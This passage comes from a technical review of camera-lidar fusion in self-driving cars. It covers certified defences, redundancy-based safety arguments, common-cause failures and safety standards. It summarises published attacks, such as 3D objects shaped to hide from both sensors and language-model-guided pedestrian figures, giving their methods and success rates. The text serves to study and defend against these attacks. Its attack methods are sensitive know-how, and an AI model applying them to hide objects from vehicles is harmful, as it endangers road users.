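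*q* = 1 − (probability that the camera subset is clean) × (probability that the lidar subset is clean)

MMCert was tested on recognising emotions from video and sound. With 8 altered frames in each input, it guaranteed correct answers for more than 40% of the test clips, while ordinary randomised ablation guaranteed none. With 10 altered frames in each, MMCert guaranteed none either.

This method works only if the networks are trained on incomplete data. Wang, Fu and colleagues trained theirs on inputs with at least 95% of the elements removed, because ordinary training gave poor accuracy on the copies. The vote share *p* is the result of a failure test, so here tolerance of missing data determines how large an attack the system can provably withstand. The proof also depends on the vote, so the same network run once on the full input would have no guarantee.

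Removing whole sensors, as modality dropout does, is not enough to protect a detector with two sensors against attack. If three copies of the detector vote, one using the camera, one using the lidar and one using both, an attack on the camera affects two of the three votes.

### Limits for 3D detection

The guarantees cover only very small attacks. MMCert's other test labels each pixel as road or not road, using a colour image and a depth image of 465,750 pixels each. Each copy keeps 9,000 colour pixels and 1,000 depth pixels. Even if every copy produces the same label, these settings can certify against at most about 32 altered pixels in each image. A 100-by-100-pixel patch alters 10,000 pixels. To certify against that many, each copy could keep at most 31 colour pixels, which is far too few to recognise a car.

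Voting is also harder to apply to detection. A road label belongs to a fixed pixel, but a 3D detector outputs a list of boxes that may differ in number and position from copy to copy, so the system would need a rule for matching them. Distant objects may return only a few laser points, and most copies would contain none of them. Voting would also be slow. MMCert used 100 copies per input, and UniBEV processes 1.6 frames per second on an older graphics card, so running UniBEV on 100 copies would take about a minute per frame.

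A defence against camera patches alone could be more practical, because it could keep all the lidar data and remove only parts of the image. Because a patch is compact, each copy could keep one vertical strip of the image instead of scattered pixels. If the strip is 50 pixels wide, the patch 100 and the image 1,242, the patch touches about 12% of the possible strips. The system would then be certain to find any car that the detector finds in more than 62% of the copies.

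A detector that works well without cameras could meet that condition for many cars, so its failure tolerance would directly help against patches. But each copy would contain only about 4% of the image, which would lose most of the camera's benefit. The guarantee also would not cover attacks on the lidar.

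## Safety arguments that rest on sensor redundancy

Training offers little assurance against attack, so the case for a fusion system's safety often rests on the second sensor itself. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Each sensor is enough, by itself, to detect any object that matters.
2. The sensors fail independently of each other.
3. When one sensor fails, the fusion step preserves the other sensor's evidence.
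4. Failure tests represent the failures that matter on the road.
5. Therefore, the vehicle will very rarely miss a dangerous object.

### The strongest version

The driver-assistance company Mobileye makes the argument most carefully. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) aim for less than one dangerous sensing mistake per billion hours of driving. Testing the whole system directly against that target would take more than a billion hours, which they equate to recording 3.3 million cars for a year.

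They propose three subsystems that use different technologies. Each one judges whether the current situation is dangerous, and the vehicle goes with the majority. Suppose each subsystem misses a danger with probability *p* in a given hour and raises a false alarm with the same probability. If the errors are independent, then

probability of a wrong majority ≤ 3*p*² for misses + 3*p*² for false alarms = 6*p*²

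This falls to one in a billion if each subsystem makes each kind of error no more than about once in 77,000 hours. Testers can check that rate separately for each subsystem, with roughly 100,000 hours of recorded driving instead of a billion.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow two subsystems to fail together up to *c* times as often as full independence would predict, which changes the bound to 6*cp*². They concede that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar. But they argue that the two sensors make different mistakes in bad weather, since a camera may miss an object while a lidar may report a ghost when particles in the air reflect its pulses. They add that the vehicle drives slowly when its lidar reports ghosts, so an unnecessary emergency stop is less dangerous.

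Mobileye still multiplies the miss probabilities of two channels, one with cameras only and one with radar and lidar, to get the chance of missing a critical object. According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, each channel builds a complete model of the surroundings and can drive a development car without the other. The company expects to validate each channel with tens of thousands of hours of data. It says a system that merges the sensors earlier would need hundreds of millions of hours after every software update.

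If each channel makes an error less than once in 30,000 hours, the pair should fail about once in 30,000 × 30,000 hours, or roughly a billion, according to a calculation in an article on MacSurfer. The article criticizes this calculation for assuming that the channels fail independently. But it is conservative in counting two errors in the same hour as a joint failure, even if they happen 40 minutes apart.

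But multiplying the channels' error rates works for only one kind of error at a time. If either of two channels can make the vehicle brake, a false alarm from either one will make it brake.

### What a shared cause does to the numbers

Suppose two channels each miss 1 object in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same object about once in a million. Now suppose that 5% of each channel's misses have a cause that affects both channels. The joint rate becomes

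0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051

or about 51 in a million. The shared cause accounts for 50 of the 51. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

In the notation of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, *c* is about 51 here. That looks manageable, since each subsystem would need only √51, or about 7, times as much test data. The trouble is that *c* is not a constant. If a share β of the misses has a common cause, then

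joint rate = β*p* + (1 − β)²*p*²

*c* = β/*p* + (1 − β)²

As the channels improve, *p* falls and *c* rises. Halving each channel's miss rate would cut the joint miss rate to a quarter if the channels were independent, but joint misses from shared causes fall only by half. For two channels to miss together once in a billion hours, each could miss as often as once in about 32,000 hours if they were independent. With β at 5%, each could miss no more than once in 50 million hours.

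Testing the channels separately gives no information about β. Engineers have to check whether each object missed by one channel was also missed by the other. Suppose each channel fails once in 100,000 hours and the target is again one joint failure in a billion hours. The vehicle meets the target only if fewer than about 1 failure in 11,000 has a shared cause. To show that with 95% confidence, engineers would need to observe about 33,000 failures, none with a shared cause, which would take 3.3 billion hours of driving.

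Road data therefore can't confirm that the channels are independent enough to make the testing practical. The evidence would have to come from engineering analysis and deliberate tests on difficult cases. Besides weather, possible shared causes of failure include a power supply, a wrong calibration, a map that both channels use, and an unusual object missing from both sets of training data.

### One object that misleads both sensors

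An attacker can also deliberately create a shared cause of failure. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, did this by changing the shapes of a traffic cone, a bench and a toy car. Paint barely affects lidar, but a change in shape alters both the lidar points and the camera image. The researchers simulated both sensors, calculated how moving each point on an object's surface would change the detectors' confidence, and moved those points by up to 2 centimetres along each axis.

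Cao and colleagues attacked detectors from the open driving systems Baidu Apollo and Autoware, which process camera and lidar data separately and merge the results by fixed rules. They counted an attack as successful only if both the camera and lidar detectors missed the object, in which case no merging rule could have recovered it from their outputs. In 100 recorded scenes per object, the attack succeeded between 91% and 100% of the time, depending on the object and the pair of detectors. Random dents of about the same size hid the cone from both detectors in only 8% of scenes. Testing with worn or damaged cones would probably have made the system look fairly safe.

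The physical tests were smaller. On a real road, a lidar detector found a 3D-printed cube in 1 of 108 frames, compared with 84 of 99 for a plain box of the same size. A second test used a real camera and lidar on a miniature road, with a printed cone at about one-seventh scale. Both detectors missed the printed cone at 18 of 20 positions, although the system had found an ordinary cone at 19 of the 20. In a driving simulator, a car running Apollo at 30 km/h hit the altered cone in all 100 runs, and it stopped in all 100 runs with the ordinary cone.

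This attack needs full knowledge of the detectors, and Cao and colleagues did not test it on a complete vehicle. They also left feature-level fusion for later work.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection*, Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues (2021) digitally placed an object on the roofs of cars to hide the cars from detectors. They optimised the object's shape and colours to work across the whole KITTI dataset. They attacked EPNet, a feature-level fusion detector, and Frustum-PointNet, a cascaded detector that first finds cars in the image and then searches only the laser points in those directions.

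EPNet lost 63% of the cars it had previously detected. Altering only the image hid 49%, while altering only the lidar data hid 6%, about as many as a plain grey sphere did. Abdelfattah and colleagues counted a car as missed if the predicted box overlapped the true one by less than 70%. These figures may therefore overstate the danger, since a vehicle might still brake for a badly placed box. The strict criterion probably explains why even the plain sphere hid 24% of cars from Frustum-PointNet.

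Two later studies attacked newer systems. In one, Cui and colleagues found that recolouring a traffic cone did little harm to the MIT BEVFusion, which missed the cone in 23% of placements. When they also changed the cone's shape by up to 10 centimetres, BEVFusion missed it in 81% of placements. DeepInteraction missed the cone in every placement in both tests.

They also adapted the method of Cao and colleagues to the same detectors, but used one shape for all scenes and left the colours unchanged, which may have weakened the attack. The adapted attack hid a cone from DeepInteraction in 73% of placements but from BEVFusion in only 3%, so an attack that usually works against one fusion system may rarely work against another.

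In *Agent-OBJ*, Li and colleagues attacked detectors without knowing their weights. A language model repeatedly edits a text description of a pedestrian, for example by adding a bag or changing the clothes, and a generator turns the description into a 3D figure. The search keeps edits that lower the scores of both YOLOv10x, which uses only a camera, and MambaFusion, which uses both sensors (and is apparently a different model from the MambaFusion of Narayanan and colleagues). Each figure took 800 queries. Without further changes, the figures also fooled the Peking University BEVFusion 99% of the time.

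The table compares the optimised objects with ordinary or randomly altered ones.

| Study and target | Missed, control object | Missed, optimised object |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues: separate camera and lidar detectors, both missing a cone | 8% (random dents) | 100% |
| Abdelfattah and colleagues: EPNet | 5% (plain sphere) | 63% |
| Abdelfattah and colleagues: Frustum-PointNet | 24% (plain sphere) | 56% |
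| Li and colleagues: MambaFusion | 20% (ordinary figure) | 96% |
| Li and colleagues: MambaFusion and YOLOv10x, both missing | 1% (ordinary figure) | 64% |

The results of Li and colleagues also allow a rough check of whether the two detectors fail independently. YOLOv10x missed 5% of the ordinary figures and MambaFusion missed 20%. If these misses were independent, both detectors would miss the same 1% of figures, which matches the observed overlap. With random edits to the figures, the detectors missed 14.1% and 35%, so independent misses would overlap on 4.9% of figures. The actual overlap was 13.9%, so MambaFusion missed nearly every figure that YOLOv10x missed.

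The sample is small (50 frames from 10 scenes), both detectors use camera images, and the random search may have favoured figures that fooled both. But the comparison illustrates how two detectors that look independent on ordinary objects can fail together on strange ones. A safety case based on independence measured in everyday driving would not reveal this danger.

Li and colleagues did not test a lidar-only detector, so a separate lidar channel might have found some of the pedestrians that both systems missed. Their attack was entirely digital, as were those of Cui and colleagues and Abdelfattah and colleagues. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on automated vehicles' perception and found that most target a single sensor and that real-world testing is limited. The success rates in the table are good evidence that such objects exist, but not of how often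 they would work on a public road.

### Where the good sensor's evidence can get lost

Even if only one sensor fails, the other sensor's evidence still has to reach the decision to brake. Whether it does depends on how the system connects the sensors to that decision.

A cascaded detector is the worst case for a redundancy argument because both steps must succeed. If the camera step in Frustum-PointNet misses a car, the detector never searches the laser points there. The chances of failure therefore add instead of multiplying. If each step misses 1 car in 1,000, the system misses about 2 in 1,000.

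A feature-level network falls in between. It produces no separate lidar detection that would be unaffected when the camera is wrong, and Cheng and colleagues exploited this with their camera-only patches. It also has no separate miss rates to multiply, so Mobileye argues that such a system must be proven safe as a whole.

Amnon Shashua of Mobileye says that a vehicle with early fusion must stop driving at once if one sensor system fails. This is too strong as a general claim about networks, since MoME and several others keep most of their accuracy without cameras. But an average score with blank cameras doesn't show that lidar evidence will override misleading images from working cameras.

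Decision-level fusion is better suited to the redundancy argument. If either detector can make the vehicle brake, no camera input can cancel a lidar detection. Engineers can also inspect and test a fixed merging rule separately from the detectors. Cao and colleagues note that such rules are easier to debug than a neural network and that developers can build safety requirements into them.

Any rule for merging camera and lidar detections has to trade missed objects against phantoms, and one that gives the camera priority can discard a correct lidar detection. No rule can recover an object that both detectors miss. Khan and colleagues also warn that the merging logic can itself be attacked.

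Each channel must also detect the particular kind of object well enough. A vehicle that paired the lidar-only PointPillars, which hardly detected bicycles, with a camera detector would have had two channels for cars but effectively one for bicycles. Newer lidar detectors do better, but the same problem arises with any object that returns very few laser points. A safety case has to establish redundancy separately for each kind of object and each distance range.

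A developer who wants the accuracy of feature-level fusion could run a separate lidar detector beside it and let either one trigger braking. A camera patch could not affect the lidar detector, although a specially shaped cone could. The second detector would require more computing and cause more false alarms. Letting it act only on large objects directly in the vehicle's path would reduce the false alarms, but it would then protect fewer people and objects.

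### What the standards ask

The main standards divide the problem by the cause of the hazard, so a safety argument based on redundancy has to address several questions.

| Document | What it would ask about two sensor channels |
|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Can one hardware or software fault disable both? |
| ISO 21448 | In which conditions, and for which objects, do both perform badly with nothing broken? |
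| ISO/PAS 8800 | Do the trained networks meet their safety requirements, and does the data support this? |
| ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation 155 | Can someone mislead one channel or both, and what harm would follow? |

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctioning electronics. It lets engineers split a demanding safety requirement between two redundant parts, each developed to a lower standard, but only if they show that the parts are sufficiently independent. They must check for failures with a common cause and for cascading failures, in which a fault in one part brings down the other. Two sensors with separate computers and power supplies could meet this requirement and still both miss an oddly shaped cone, since this can happen without a malfunction.

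ISO 21448, *Road vehicles. Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), covers hazards that arise without a fault. Its introduction explains that systems which sense their surroundings can behave dangerously even when they are free of the faults that ISO 26262 addresses. Poor detection in fog is a typical example. The 2022 edition is current but under review. It expressly excludes cybersecurity threats, so a manufacturer could follow it carefully and test both channels in every kind of weather without ever testing an adversarial object.

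ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends safety engineering to AI components in road vehicles. Under it, developers set safety requirements for a trained model, manage its training and test data, and assemble evidence that the model meets the requirements. Data management is relevant to shared causes of failure because two networks trained on similar data may fail on the same inputs.

Attacks fall mainly under the cybersecurity rules. UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to run a certified cybersecurity management system and to show that each vehicle type is protected before it can go on sale. According to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*, the regulation has covered all new vehicles in the European Union since July 2024 and new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026. Manufacturers commonly use ISO/SAE 21434 to meet the regulation. LDRA, a software-testing company, says the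 standard requires manufacturers to analyze threats, rate their impact and have a process for responding to weaknesses that appear after sale.

The regulation's definitions are broad enough that a cybersecurity analysis could cover a cone on the road, even though no hacking is involved. In the version from the Official Journal of the European Union (2025), a threat is a potential cause of an unwanted incident that may harm a system, organisation or individual, and a vulnerability can be a weakness in a "mitigation" as well as in the asset it protects. An object that misleads both sensors could therefore be a threat, and a merging rule that lets one sensor overrule the other could be a vulnerability. An authority might still read "cyber" more narrowly.

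The regulation's Annex 5 lists known threats and mitigations. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2022) reports that a workshop of regulators thought this annex should not become a checklist and that the manufacturer's own threat analysis matters most. If the annex does not list an attack on both sensors, the manufacturer should not omit it from the analysis for that reason alone.

None of these documents allows evidence about one cause to substitute for evidence about another. Showing that the sensors don't share a power supply, for example, gives a manufacturer part of the evidence it needs for ISO 26262 but almost none of what it needs for cybersecurity.

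### Rare, costly and brief attacks

The simplest good defense of the redundancy argument is that attacks like these may be so rare that they hardly affect overall safety. Someone who wants to cause a crash can already drop a rock from a bridge, which requires neither a 3D printer nor a copy of the vehicle's software.

The reply that attacks are rare has force, but a strict safety target requires them to be very rare. Suppose that two independent channels together miss 1 ordinary object in a million, and that an adversarial object fools both 90% of the time. The total miss rate doubles if just 1 object in about 900,000 is adversarial. Attacks are also unevenly spread, since a single cone could affect every passing vehicle that runs the same software, and they could become more common after someone publishes a working design. Past frequency is therefore a weak guide to future risk. An altered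 cone is also harder to notice than a rock. In a survey of 105 people by Cao and colleagues, participants generally found it as innocent-looking as a normal cone.

Redundancy does make attacks harder, which is a better argument for it. If separate channels can each trigger braking, a printed pattern alone cannot hide a car that the lidar detects, so the attacker needs a shape that works on both sensors. Among feature-level detectors, the added difficulty depends on the design. Cui and colleagues had to change the cone's shape as well as its colours to hide it reliably from BEVFusion, but changing the colours alone was enough for DeepInteraction.

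The need for inside knowledge also makes an attack harder, though less than it may seem. The shapes that Cao and colleagues designed for one pair of detectors fooled other pairs about 75% of the time. Li and colleagues needed only the detectors' final outputs, but an attacker would still need a copy of the system, or a close substitute, to run hundreds of queries with simulated objects.

Some attacks are too brief to matter. The road patch that Cheng and colleagues tested at different distances had almost no effect from 10 metres away, so a slow vehicle might detect the people it had hidden in time to stop. The altered cone, by contrast, had an average success rate above 95% at distances from 5 to 35 metres, which covers the braking distance at ordinary town speeds.

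Tracking can't help if the system never detected the object. In the simulated drives of Cao and colleagues, both detectors missed the cone in every frame. Cui and colleagues tested BEVFormer, the camera-only detector that also uses earlier frames. It missed the adversarial cone 71% of the time when the earlier frames showed an ordinary cone, and 86% of the time when all the frames showed the adversarial one. The ordinary frames helped a little, but in a real attack the earlier frames would show the adversarial cone too.

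Defences inside the detectors also help only partly. Smoothing the sensor data reduced the success rate of Cao and colleagues' attack from 100% to 66% for the cone, and retraining the camera detector on adversarial benches reduced it to 69% for the bench. They did not test attackers who adapt to these defences, and other researchers have shown that adaptive attacks can defeat this kind of smoothing. Adding radar or more widely spaced sensors would probably make an attack harder to design, since one shape would have to work on more kinds of measurement or from more angles. Tests are needed to show how much harder, because shape also affects radar.

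### A narrower argument

The evidence can support a more limited claim than the one at the start of this section:

- For listed kinds of object, at stated distances and in stated conditions, the vehicle has two separate channels that can each detect the object and make the vehicle brake.
- If one sensor fails or someone misleads it, the other channel can still make the vehicle brake.
- The second channel reduces ordinary misses by a measured factor.
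- Objects designed to mislead both channels remain a risk, which the developer estimates with attack tests against a stated kind of attacker.

Engineers can measure how often the lidar channel misses objects that the camera channel also missed, rather than assume that the two fail independently. If they collect 300 objects that the camera channel missed and the lidar channel found all of them, they can say with 95% confidence that the lidar channel misses fewer than 1% of such objects. If each channel misses 1 object in 1,000 overall, this supports a joint miss rate of at most 10 in a million, compared with the 1 in a million that assuming independence would give. The 300 objects must include enough rain, darkness, distant pedestrians and odd shapes to represent the conditions in the safety claim.

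The developer would need four other kinds of test. The first is to run each channel alone and record whether it detects each object before the vehicle has to start braking, since an average over a whole dataset is not enough.

Engineers should also test the merging rule with deliberately wrong inputs. They could replace the camera channel's output with an empty list, a confident report of a clear road, or objects in the wrong places, and check that a correct lidar detection still triggers braking every time. They could then swap the sensors' roles and repeat the test, and count the false alarms that the rule lets through.

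Attack tests should target the whole system, including the merging rule and the tracker. They should cover attacks on the camera alone, attacks on the lidar alone, and attacks that change both the shape and the colours of a single object. Randomly altered objects of the same size would serve as controls. The developer should repeat these tests after every major update, because an attack that fails on one version of the software may work on the next.

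Finally, a closed-road test with real sensors and printed objects should measure whether the vehicle stops in time. Cao and colleagues came closest to this. They tested the printed objects on parts of the system but ran the full driving software only in simulation.

A developer cannot use this argument for a vehicle whose only detector is a feature-level network, however well the network performs without camera input. The developer would first have to add a separate lidar channel that can trigger braking, or prove a limit on how far camera input can lower the network's final score.
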